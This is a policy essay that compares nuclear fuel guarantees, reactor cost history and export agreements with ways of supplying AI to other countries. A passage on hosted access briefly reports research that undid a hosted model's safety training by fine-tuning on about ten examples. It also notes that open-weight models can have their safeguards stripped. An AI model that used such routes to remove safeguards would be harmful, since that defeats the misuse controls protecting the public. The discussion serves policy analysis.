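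The Group of 77 and China told the IAEA Board that they rejected any attempt to discourage a peaceful technology because of its "alleged 'sensitivity'" (G-77, 2009). They also raised practical objections. Reactors run on finished fuel assemblies, not raw LEU. A country that can't make the assemblies would need a manufacturer's help, and the design usually belongs to the company that built the reactor. The bank would be useless for reactors that run on natural uranium. A government that cut off supplies could claim that the problem was commercial or technical, then try to use the IAEA to block help from the bank.

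The group also objected to excluding a country merely because the Board was considering a report on its safeguards. An accusation could lead to such a report, so rivals might be able to get a country disqualified before anyone had shown that it broke a rule. The final conditions kept a test of this kind. That is understandable for a bank meant to discourage proliferation, but it gives a government under suspicion another reason to want its own plant.

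The complaint about finished fuel turned out to be right. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several European countries with Soviet-designed reactors wanted to stop depending on Russian fuel. Their main difficulty was finding another company that could make fuel assemblies that fit their reactors. A stock of LEU would not have solved this. They turned to Western manufacturers that had developed substitutes.

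### What a fuel guarantee cannot offer

Countries have sought enrichment for many reasons besides worry about supply. The IAEA experts list prestige, the hope of industrial benefits, plans to sell enrichment abroad and, in a few cases, the wish for a weapon or the option to build one. A fuel guarantee addresses only the worry about supply. It doesn't give a government the prestige of mastering a difficult technology or the option to build a weapon.

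The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a country that accepted the trade. It gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, then built four large power reactors. But it chose this policy before the IAEA's fuel bank existed, and it mainly wanted access to foreign reactors. Fuel guarantees probably suit countries that already prefer to buy their fuel and persuade few others.

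Iran is the hardest case. In spring 2025, American and Iranian negotiators considered a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for civilian use. Accounts differ on where the idea came from. RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* reported that Iran's foreign minister had presented a version on 11 May that included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Dawn reported that the Iranian foreign ministry denied this. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) reported that Oman had raised the idea and Washington had then adopted it.

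The proposal that the American envoy Steve Witkoff sent on 31 May would have barred Iran from building new enrichment facilities and made it stop developing new centrifuges, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The IAEA and the United States would have monitored the consortium. The United States wanted the consortium's plant outside Iran. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) reports that a senior Iranian official was open to the idea only if the plant was inside the country.

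The disagreement about location mattered because either choice could defeat the plan's purpose. If the plant were abroad, Iran would again own a share of a facility that another government could shut it out of, as with Eurodif. If it were in Iran, foreign staff could watch the work, but Iran could expel them and keep the machines. The experts of 2005 had called this danger breakout and identified it as a weakness of any shared plant.

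Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, rejected the American proposal on 4 June, according to *Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025). Israel attacked Iran nine days later. After the war, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations again showed interest in a consortium, Iran International reported, but the governments had never agreed on its location.

In February 2026 Witkoff offered free fuel for Iran's research reactors. The Iranian negotiators called this "an assault on our dignity", and Witkoff took their refusal as a sign that they only wanted to enrich. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026) disputes that inference, pointing out that the United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement while Iran was complying, and had joined the attack on Iran in June 2025 while the two were still negotiating. American fuel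 would also have required a cooperation agreement that Congress could block.

Both readings could be right, since Iran had good reasons to distrust the offer and might still have refused a reliable one. By June the two sides had moved on to how long Iran would suspend enrichment, and President Trump suggested 15 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. In November the talks stalled over Iran's existing uranium, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

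### Supplying AI without the weights

The simplest form of hosted access is an ordinary account with an AI company. A benefit-sharing program could pay for such accounts in poorer countries, as O'Keefe proposes, and help hospitals, schools and ministries use them.

A larger customer might want reserved capacity in a data centre, so that it does not have to compete with other users when demand is high. The owner could run this capacity abroad or build it in the customer's country. OpenAI launched a program in May 2025 to develop data centres with foreign governments, and the United Arab Emirates became its first partner.

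Many countries have little computing capacity of their own. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip that AI models need. China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with these chips. Training capacity is even more concentrated. The United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the large computing clusters in Gomes's data, and China has about 15 percent.

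Sharing older capabilities could soon cost suppliers very little. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Frontier models remain expensive, though, and poorer countries might resent getting only last year's models. Hatz notes that proposals built around a club of advanced countries risk widening the divide between those countries and everyone else, a criticism people also make of the nuclear regime.

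Eurodif is a closer precedent for dedicated capacity than a fuel bank is. Several countries could pay for a data centre and each receive a share of its computing time, while the weights stay with the developer. They could also end up committed to paying for capacity they did not need, as Italy was. The risk may be greater with AI because chips lose value quickly, so members would need to be able to sell or trade their shares.

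The data centre's location would also matter. If it is abroad, the host country can switch it off. If it is in the customer's country, the weights have to be there too, at least in encrypted form, and the customer's government could seize the building. Some chips can keep a model encrypted while they run it, but protecting the weights from a government that has the hardware and plenty of time is much harder than protecting them from an ordinary thief.

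### Fuel compared with a capability

A fuel supplier and the owner of a hosted model both keep the means of production, so customers have to keep returning to them, which gives them a chance to enforce conditions. However, AI customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation.

But a hosted model gives customers its capabilities immediately, while imported fuel is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment, even if the supplier's inspections fail. If the model can find and exploit flaws in software, a customer who gets past its safeguards can use that ability without having the weights. Hosted access is therefore only as safe as the owner's safeguards and monitoring.

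The weakness is greater if customers can adapt the model. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's customisation service, with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. That was an early model, and the owner of a hosted model can screen the training examples or delete the altered version, which it could not do with a downloaded copy. But countries will want models adapted to their languages and laws, so hosted access that includes customisation needs stronger checks than a plain subscription.

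An AI supplier that monitors for misuse also learns much more about its customers than a fuel supplier learns about a utility. It may see a government's tax records, draft laws or military plans. An independent auditor, or automatic checks that store only suspicious requests, would reduce this exposure, but each would make some misuse harder to spot. Many governments will probably buy hosted access for schools and hospitals but refuse to use it for defence, where suppliers most want to monitor use.

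### The fear of being cut off

Customers of a hosted model have no stock to draw on if the supply stops, as foreign customers of Anthropic's strongest models found in June 2026. A country that runs its public services on one foreign model therefore has more reason to want a guarantee of supply than a country with one reactor.

The nuclear schemes suggest several kinds of guarantee. The least demanding would resemble Britain's promise on enrichment. A government would agree not to interrupt existing AI contracts for political reasons. The Group of 77's objection would apply, because the government could claim that a political cutoff was a response to misuse or a security problem. An outside panel could judge such claims, but a supplier worried about a dangerous capability would want to act before the panel ruled. A reasonable compromise might let the supplier suspend the dangerous functions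 at once while keeping ordinary services running until the panel decided.

The IAEA experts also considered having enrichment companies jointly guarantee supply to one another's customers. AI companies could do the same. But if all the companies were American, one order from the US government could stop them all, so a useful guarantee would need suppliers under different governments.

An international body could go further and keep copies of frontier models, running them for eligible countries that had lost access. This would be the closest equivalent of the bank in Kazakhstan, but it would be harder to maintain because a stored model, unlike stored uranium, soon becomes outdated. The copies would also be a target for thieves, and developers would have to trust the body with their most valuable secret. The body could instead store slightly older models, which would be enough to keep a hospital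 or tax office working.

### Open-weight models as a supply of their own

Countries can already get something like this reserve for free by downloading open-weight models. These trail the best models by some months, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. No board decides whether a country is eligible, and once it has a copy, no foreign supplier can switch it off.

Gomes considers open-weight models one of the few practical routes to national AI capacity for countries that cannot train their own. These countries can adapt a smaller model to local needs and keep sensitive data at home. Gomes also argues that restricting such models without offering a supervised alternative would push users towards smuggled chips, foreign services and software that nobody monitors. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited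 AI tools.

The survey is better evidence about employees, who can open a website in seconds, than about governments. But the general argument is plausible. Gomes thinks subsidising access to monitored cloud services would keep more users on them, although people trying to avoid oversight would still leave. The best argument for a fuel-bank approach to AI is likewise that it would attract the large majority of users, who have nothing to hide.

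Open-weight models give only partial independence. A country that downloads one has not learned to train the next, so it still relies on foreign developers to keep publishing. The largest models also need more computing power than many countries have. But anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. This is like giving a customer a permanent supply of reactor fuel without inspections, except that the model has fewer barriers to misuse than the fuel.

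Freely downloadable models limit the conditions a supplier of hosted models can impose. If a free model does the job nearly as well, a government will accept registration and basic monitoring, but probably not inspectors or a promise never to train its own models. Suppliers can ask for more when they offer something a download does not include, such as computing capacity, technical help or the latest advances in network defense. They would have to keep renewing the offer, because any model's advantage lasts only until an open one catches up.

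## "Too cheap to meter": what nuclear power was expected to be worth

The more customers value a product, the more its supplier can ask of them and the more they lose by going without it. Governments that joined the nuclear bargain expected nuclear power to provide a large share of the world's electricity by the end of the century. It provided far less, so they may have lost less than they expected by accepting the bargain's limits.

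### Lewis Strauss's prediction

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told the National Association of Science Writers in New York on 16 September 1954 that future generations would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. In the same passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, he predicted fast and safe travel under the sea, much longer lives, and an end to great famines. Eisenhower had opened nuclear power to private companies 17 days before the speech.

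Strauss did not say what would generate this electricity, and people have argued about it since. A trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, claimed in 1980 that he was hinting at fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. The AEC had a fusion program that Strauss championed but could not mention because it was secret. If he meant fusion, his failed prediction does not count against ordinary reactors.

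Strauss almost certainly meant fission. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, searched Strauss's papers for evidence that he meant fusion and found none. Wellock reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that the staff's suggestions for the speech were about reactors and other current business, and that the speech itself dealt with fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about the quotation and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors. He repeated the prediction, compared such power to water that was too cheap to meter, and said the day might be "close at hand". But when he revealed the fusion program in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

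But he was probably speaking only for himself. He told the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions, but that he would make some "as a person". Electricity companies disliked the phrase. The president of one Cleveland company called it a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, someone would still have to pay for the power station and the wires. Construction costs turned out to be nuclear power's main economic problem.

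### Forecasts for the year 2000

Official forecasters were more careful than Strauss, but they also greatly overestimated nuclear power's growth. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, surveyed their forecasts in the IAEA's journal in 1975. The IAEA's most likely figure for world nuclear capacity in 2000 was 3,600 gigawatts, close to 40 percent of all generating capacity. That would have required thousands of reactors, since a large one produces about one gigawatt.

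Later forecasts were lower. Oak Ridge National Laboratory records that in 1975 the AEC's successor in energy research cut the low estimate for the United States from 850 to 625 gigawatts. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, considered a scenario of 340 gigawatts in 1979. By 1980, the world forecast in Krymm and Charpentier's *Nuclear Power Development* had fallen to between about 1,030 and 1,650 gigawatts. Actual American capacity in 2000 was 98 gigawatts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

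| Forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 | United States (gigawatts) | World (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, December 1974 | 850–1,400 | 2,450–3,950 |
| IAEA, 1974 | | 3,600 most likely, 5,300 at most |
| AEC's successor, 1975 | 625 (low estimate) | |
| GAO scenario, 1979 | 340 | |
| Krymm and Charpentier, 1980 | | 1,030–1,650 |
| Actual capacity in 2000 | 98 | about 350 |

The forecasts did not improve with experience. In 1962 American forecasters expected the country to have 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1980. They raised this to 145 in 1967 and 151 in 1971, then lowered it to 102 in 1974. The United States had about 52 gigawatts in 1980, so the 1962 forecast was the closest.

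Goodman and Krymm knew about the delays, the difficulty of raising money and the public's doubts. But oil prices had just quadrupled, and the economic case for nuclear power looked overwhelming. They expected nuclear fuel to cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.6 cents for oil, so a nuclear plant would recover its higher construction cost within three or four years. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* describes a 1974 official American analysis that found nuclear power could compete with coal even if a plant's capital cost rose by 40 percent.

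Costs rose by much more than that. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) reports that 75 American plants started between 1966 and 1977 cost 2.1 to 3.8 times their initial estimates, after adjusting for inflation.

Nuclear power now supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity, down from around 17 percent in the mid-1990s. That figure comes from *Global highlights for 2025*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's own group. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026), by a critic of the industry, gives almost the same one. Output reached a record in 2025, and so did capacity in mid-2026, at 375 gigawatts. But the industry has barely grown in a quarter of a century, while total demand for electricity has risen.

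### How much construction costs rose

Researchers usually compare reactors by "overnight cost", which is what a plant would cost if it could be built overnight, with no interest to pay. This makes it easier to compare plants built at different interest rates, but it leaves out interest, which is a large part of the total cost. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a plant in equal yearly amounts and pays 8 percent interest. When the plant opens, the company will owe about $12.7 billion if construction took six years, or about $16.4 billion if it took twelve.

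The United States had the worst cost record among the large nuclear countries. Koomey and Hultman examined 99 American reactors in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007). The busbar cost is the cost of each unit of electricity as it leaves the plant, including construction, fuel and operation. They argued that anyone who forecasts costs far from the historical median should provide a better justification. Excluding interest during construction, the last American plant cost seven times as much to build per unit of capacity as the first, according to *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015).

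Reactor costs rose even in France, where conditions should have kept them down. One national utility ordered reactors in large batches of the same design, and the government backed the program throughout. France built 58 reactors this way and got close to 80 percent of its electricity from them. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, found that the cost per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between the first and last generations. The first six reactors took an average of 63 months to build, and the last four took 126. Grubler calls this "negative learning" because costs rose as the builders gained experience.

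Escobar Rangel and Lévêque later used construction spending published by the French government's auditors and found that costs had risen by a factor of only about 1.5, much less than the earlier estimate. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016) that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs and averaged reactors in pairs, which hides some of the variation. French costs clearly rose, but the size of the increase is still uncertain.

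The broadest study, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all those built. It found "no inherent cost escalation trend" in nuclear technology. Costs rose much more slowly in several countries than in the United States, and they fell continuously in South Korea. South Korea began by importing proven foreign designs, and a single company designs, builds and runs its reactors.

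Koomey and colleagues reply that the data do not support this conclusion. Costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country in the study, and the falling Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility and have not been independently audited. They also object to leaving out interest, since longer construction was one of the main problems. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, answer that their critics confuse whether costs rose over time with whether individual projects exceeded their estimates.

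That distinction is fair, but the critics are right about the interest. South Korea's record gives good reason to doubt that rising costs are unavoidable, though it is a poor basis for predicting that costs will fall elsewhere, especially when only the utility has seen the accounts.

The newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, continued the old pattern. They started up in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, roughly two and a half times the budget, or $15,900 per kilowatt of capacity. If investors want a return of 8 percent a year and the plant runs 90 percent of the time, that return alone comes to about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, before fuel and staff.

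### Why costs rose

Safety regulation is the most familiar explanation for the extra cost. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and American regulators added requirements while dozens of plants were still under construction. The French data also show that reactors with better safety records cost more to build, which supports the industry's argument that some of the extra money paid for extra safety.

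But regulation can't be the whole explanation. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident. Costs also rose in France, where the rules were stable. The Breakthrough Institute, where two of the seven-country study's authors worked, summarized the study in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The summary mentions a Florida reactor that was built under the same regulator as other American reactors but took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

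The best breakdown of the causes is in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), which tracks how each component of the cost of American plants changed. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. At recent plants, workers did as little as one-thirteenth of the work per hour that industry estimates assumed.

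Building larger reactors made these problems worse. Engineers expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt, as bigger ships and boilers often are. In France, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that a 1 percent increase in size raised costs by 1.31 percent. Larger reactors were more complex and took longer to build, so the savings disappeared. Building the same design repeatedly reduced costs, but French planners kept moving to larger designs.

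Weak demand explains the missing orders better than it explains the cost of each plant. In 1973 a French government commission expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but France used about 430. The IAEA observed in 1989 that slower growth in electricity use had led utilities in industrial countries to cancel or delay plants. Weak demand can also raise the cost of a half-built plant, because a utility that doesn't need the plant soon has little reason to hurry, and it pays more interest when construction takes longer.

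These causes are hard to separate. When the rules change halfway through construction, workers have to wait for new drawings, which shows up in the accounts as low productivity, and a larger plant has more work to redo. Still, the evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that regulators alone made nuclear power expensive. The 2025 orders aim to speed up American licensing, but faster approval would not by itself make a building site more productive.

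### Reactors for data centres

AI companies have given the nuclear industry its best news in decades. Couture and van de Wiel list the main agreements signed by large technology companies as of November 2026:

| Company | Existing or restarted plants | Planned small reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Restart of a 0.8-gigawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, due in late 2027 | |
| Google | Restart of the 0.6-gigawatt Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, due in 2029 | 0.5 gigawatts by 2035 |
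| Amazon | 1.9 gigawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania | Target of 5 gigawatts by 2039 |
| Meta | Supply from the Clinton plant in Illinois and plants owned by Vistra | Included in a total of up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035 |

The Microsoft restart involves the reactor at Three Mile Island that did not melt down. Together, the two restarts would return 1.4 gigawatts to service. Buying power from a plant that is already running may keep it open, but it does not add a reactor. The small reactors would be new, but they are the least certain part of the list. Guerra and Khlaaf count only five small modular reactors in operation worldwide, after decades of development.

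This revival is still at an early stage. Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, according to the World Nuclear Association. The association calculates that tripling world capacity by 2050, as 38 countries have pledged to do, would eventually require building reactors at about six times the current rate.

None of the four companies has disclosed the price it will pay. They may be willing to pay more than an ordinary utility, because a data centre full of expensive chips loses a lot of money when it has no power. That could allow some projects to go ahead that would otherwise be too expensive, but it would not make nuclear electricity cheap for anyone else.

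### What nuclear restraint cost

If the forecasts of the 1970s had come true, limits on sensitive technology would have been much harder to maintain. Goodman and Krymm expected low-cost uranium reserves to be nearly exhausted by about 1990, so their main forecast for 2000 included 856 gigawatts of fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they use. That is more than twice the capacity of all the world's reactors today, and it excludes the Soviet Union and other centrally planned economies. Breeders depend on reprocessing, so separated plutonium would have been an ordinary commercial fuel in many countries.

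Instead, uranium stayed cheap and hardly anyone built breeders. When President Carter asked other countries to give up reprocessing in 1977, he seemed to be asking them to sacrifice an essential industry, but the countries that went without reprocessing lost very little. The United States could also keep refusing to export enrichment and reprocessing plants without depriving many customers of something they needed.

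The timing complicates this explanation, because the NPT opened for signature in 1968, when forecasts for nuclear power were still rising quickly. Governments joined partly because the treaty promised them access to nuclear power, not because they thought it was worth little. Disappointment came later and made existing promises easier to keep.

Nuclear power's value also helped to enforce restraint in some places. Washington could put pressure on Taiwan by threatening to withhold nuclear supplies only because Taiwan valued them. The bargain seems to have worked best where customers wanted reactors badly enough for a threat to withhold fuel to be effective, and had little commercial use for enrichment or reprocessing plants, which were more dangerous and usually a poor investment.

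The dangerous and commercial uses of AI may be harder to separate than those of nuclear power, because the abilities that worry governments, such as finding flaws in software, are often abilities that customers pay for. If AI turns out to be as valuable as its developers expect, a country that accepts limits on it will give up much more than Carter asked countries to give up, and some were unwilling to give up even that.

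### "Intelligence too cheap to meter"

Sam Altman adapted Strauss's phrase for AI. In July 2024 he announced OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini on X with the words "towards intelligence too cheap to meter", and gave its price as 15 cents per million input tokens. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that intelligence too cheap to meter was "well within grasp", and that its cost should eventually fall to near the cost of electricity.

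This prediction has already held up better than Strauss's on price. The 280-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-3.5 is one example, and some newer models are also very cheap for what they can do. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Ember at 36 on its index of general ability and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44, and found that Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task.

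Koomey and colleagues offer a reason to expect AI to keep avoiding nuclear power's rising costs. They contrast reactors, which workers build one at a time on site, with solar panels, which factories mass-produce. Reactors became more expensive almost everywhere, while solar panels became much cheaper. Chips also come from factories, and copying a finished model costs almost nothing. But data centres and their power supplies are construction projects and could face some of the same delays as reactors.

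Falling prices do not guarantee that AI companies will recover what they spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, based on company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of this is for AI, and buildings last longer than chips. But if the 2026 spending had to pay for itself within five years, it would need to bring in about $148 billion a year, before electricity, staff costs or any profit.

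Revenue has grown quickly from a much lower base. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. The following month Anthropic said its own was $14 billion. In November 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. About 93 percent of it came from data centres.

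Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence of AI's value than OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, because much of the money Nvidia receives is other companies' capital spending on AI. Orders show what buyers expect a technology to be worth, and they may be wrong. Reactor manufacturers also had full order books in the early 1970s. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes largely from people and companies that use the models, though some of those customers are AI start-ups spending their investors' money.

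The strongest evidence that AI can do valuable work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

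Nuclear power never had a comparable result. Its forecasters extrapolated from orders and estimates for unfinished plants, while the index measures completed work. But the index does not measure the effort of checking which results are good. A client who receives an unusable result more than half the time has to check everything, and may decide that hiring a person is still easier. Freelance projects also have clear instructions and a definite end, which many jobs lack.

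### Signs that AI's value had been overestimated

Nuclear forecasters kept lowering their estimates for years before most people accepted that the boom was over. The IAEA, for example, repeatedly cut its projections during the 1980s. Repeated cuts to AI companies' revenue forecasts would be a similar early warning, particularly if they continued while the companies' models were still improving. A wave of data centre cancellations would be another, since American utilities were cancelling reactors even before the Three Mile Island accident.

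Evidence from customers would be more convincing. If AI is worth what its developers expect, businesses that use it heavily should produce more with the same staff and keep paying for it after the trial period. If scores on the Remote Labor Index rose for several years but clients still hired as many freelancers at the same rates, the index would be measuring something customers do not much need. If scores instead stalled at around 40 percent, that would suggest the remaining work is harder than recent progress implies.

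A financial crash would be more ambiguous, because competition could push prices so low that AI companies lost money while their customers benefited enormously. Investors would then have overestimated the profits but not the value of the technology, and a country would give up just as much by going without it. Nuclear power, by contrast, disappointed customers as well as investors because its electricity was expensive. The main indicator to watch is whether people still want more AI when it is cheap.

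## Whether competition to sell weakens the conditions of sale

A customer who badly wants a product can still refuse a supplier's conditions if someone else will sell it without them. The conditions a supplier can impose therefore depend on how much better its offer is than the next best one. Rival suppliers can avoid undercutting each other by agreeing on common conditions. A government can forbid its own companies to sell without such conditions, and accept some lost sales.

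### What a 123 agreement asks for

American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until its government has signed a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. A buyer without nuclear weapons has to keep all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, protect what it receives from theft, and promise not to use it for weapons. It also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material, or to transfer anything it receives to another country.

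If the buyer breaks the agreement, the United States can demand everything back. One contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* thinks it is unrealistic to expect a government that has broken its word to hand over its reactors.

The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, which US law does not require of buyers. American officials call this stricter commitment the "gold standard". In return, the United States promised the Emirates terms no less favourable than those of other countries in the Middle East, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). If a neighbour gets a better deal, the Emirates can ask to renegotiate. A concession to one buyer can therefore weaken the conditions that another has already accepted.

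The Emirates bought their reactors from South Korea, but they still needed the agreement with the United States because the Korean design used American technology. Competition did not weaken the conditions in this case, because South Korea needed American consent to make the sale.

### Rival offers in the 1970s

By the mid-1970s the United States was refusing to export enrichment and reprocessing plants, so its competitors could win orders by including them. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor but could not match the offer. France had signed a contract in 1974 to build a reprocessing plant for Pakistan.

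Neither Brazil nor Pakistan had joined the NPT. West Germany's sale to Brazil and France's sale to Pakistan both came with IAEA safeguards, so the sellers could say they were breaking no rules. The United States put pressure on both sellers. West Germany kept its contract, while France withdrew from its deal in 1978, after Pakistan had received most of the plans. The German enrichment method never worked on a commercial scale, and Brazil's navy secretly developed centrifuges instead.

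India's 1974 nuclear test led seven suppliers, including West Germany, France and the Soviet Union, to start meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines published in 1978, they called for restraint in exporting sensitive technology but did not ban such exports.

In 1978 Congress made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material a condition of American exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt this condition until 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret program. For fourteen years, American companies had to require these safeguards while several of their competitors did not.

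In September 2008 the group exempted India, a very large customer, from the 1992 rule. The rule had ruled out most sales to India, which had never joined the NPT and kept some of its reactors closed to inspectors. The Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner and persuaded the other members to grant the exemption. India agreed to put more of its civilian reactors under safeguards, accept an Additional Protocol and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, but it did not have to stop making material for weapons.

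American companies gained little from the exception for India. By 2025 none had begun building a reactor there, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Also in 2010, China went ahead with plans to sell Pakistan two more reactors, arguing that an older agreement exempted them from the group's rule. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and its members were in a weaker position to object after making an exception for India.

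### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia is the best recent test of whether an American government will keep strict conditions when it might lose a sale. In 2008 the Saudis said they intended to buy reactor fuel abroad instead of enriching uranium. By 2019 their energy minister wanted "the full cycle", which includes enrichment. The Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations all negotiated with the Saudis without settling the conditions. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that his country would get a nuclear weapon if Iran did.

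The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement in July 2026. It sets up a two-year joint study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. The agreement doesn't give American consent to enrichment in advance, but a future administration could agree to it after the study. Any enrichment would at first have to stay below 5 percent, though the limit could rise to 19.9 percent after a second study. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement.

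Saudi Arabia also does not have to accept the Additional Protocol. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), a separate arrangement gives IAEA inspectors some of the same access, but apparently only at sites connected with American cooperation, which would not include a secret plant.

Scholars at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy disagree about how bad this is. One finds the text "far more reassuring" than early reports because Saudi Arabia seems to have promised to work only with the United States, which gives Washington an effective veto over enrichment. Another warns that the inspections depend on the Saudis keeping that promise. The veto may also have a time limit. Davenport cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study finds against enrichment, Saudi Arabia can pursue it alone or with another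 partner after ten years. The agreement itself lasts thirty years, and two side letters remain confidential.

Supporters of the agreement say the realistic alternative was a Saudi program supplied by someone else. Companies from China, France, Russia and South Korea were approved bidders in 2024, and some of their governments might have set weaker conditions. But Saudi Arabia had been talking to possible suppliers since 2017 and had repeatedly extended the bidding without choosing one. It could have bought a Chinese or Russian reactor if one had been nearly as good for its purposes. The delay suggests that the Saudis valued something only Washington could offer, such as a closer security relationship, and that American negotiators could have held out for more. It could equally mean that a country with so much oil and gas did not need to hurry.

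Money mattered to the American side in its nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* describes a "multi-billion-dollar partnership" with "great access for American companies". WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* reports that Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, objected to the government helping proliferation "just because U.S. companies stand to make a profit".

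But profit is probably not the whole explanation. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found very little sign that concern about proliferation guided suppliers' choices, and found that they favoured allies and the enemies of their enemies. The Saudi agreement fits that pattern well, since the Gulf states had taken most of Iran's retaliation against the United States and doubted that Washington would protect them. President Trump also added a strategic demand, saying the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and so recognising Israel, though the agreement does not mention this.

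Congress received the agreement on 24 August. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a resolution against it, which would normally require overriding a veto. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, published on 3 December 2026, AGSI expected the agreement to come into force later that month.

### What American chip deals ask for

American policy on AI chips changed even faster. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy at all. The rule limited how many advanced chips each country in the large middle group could import.

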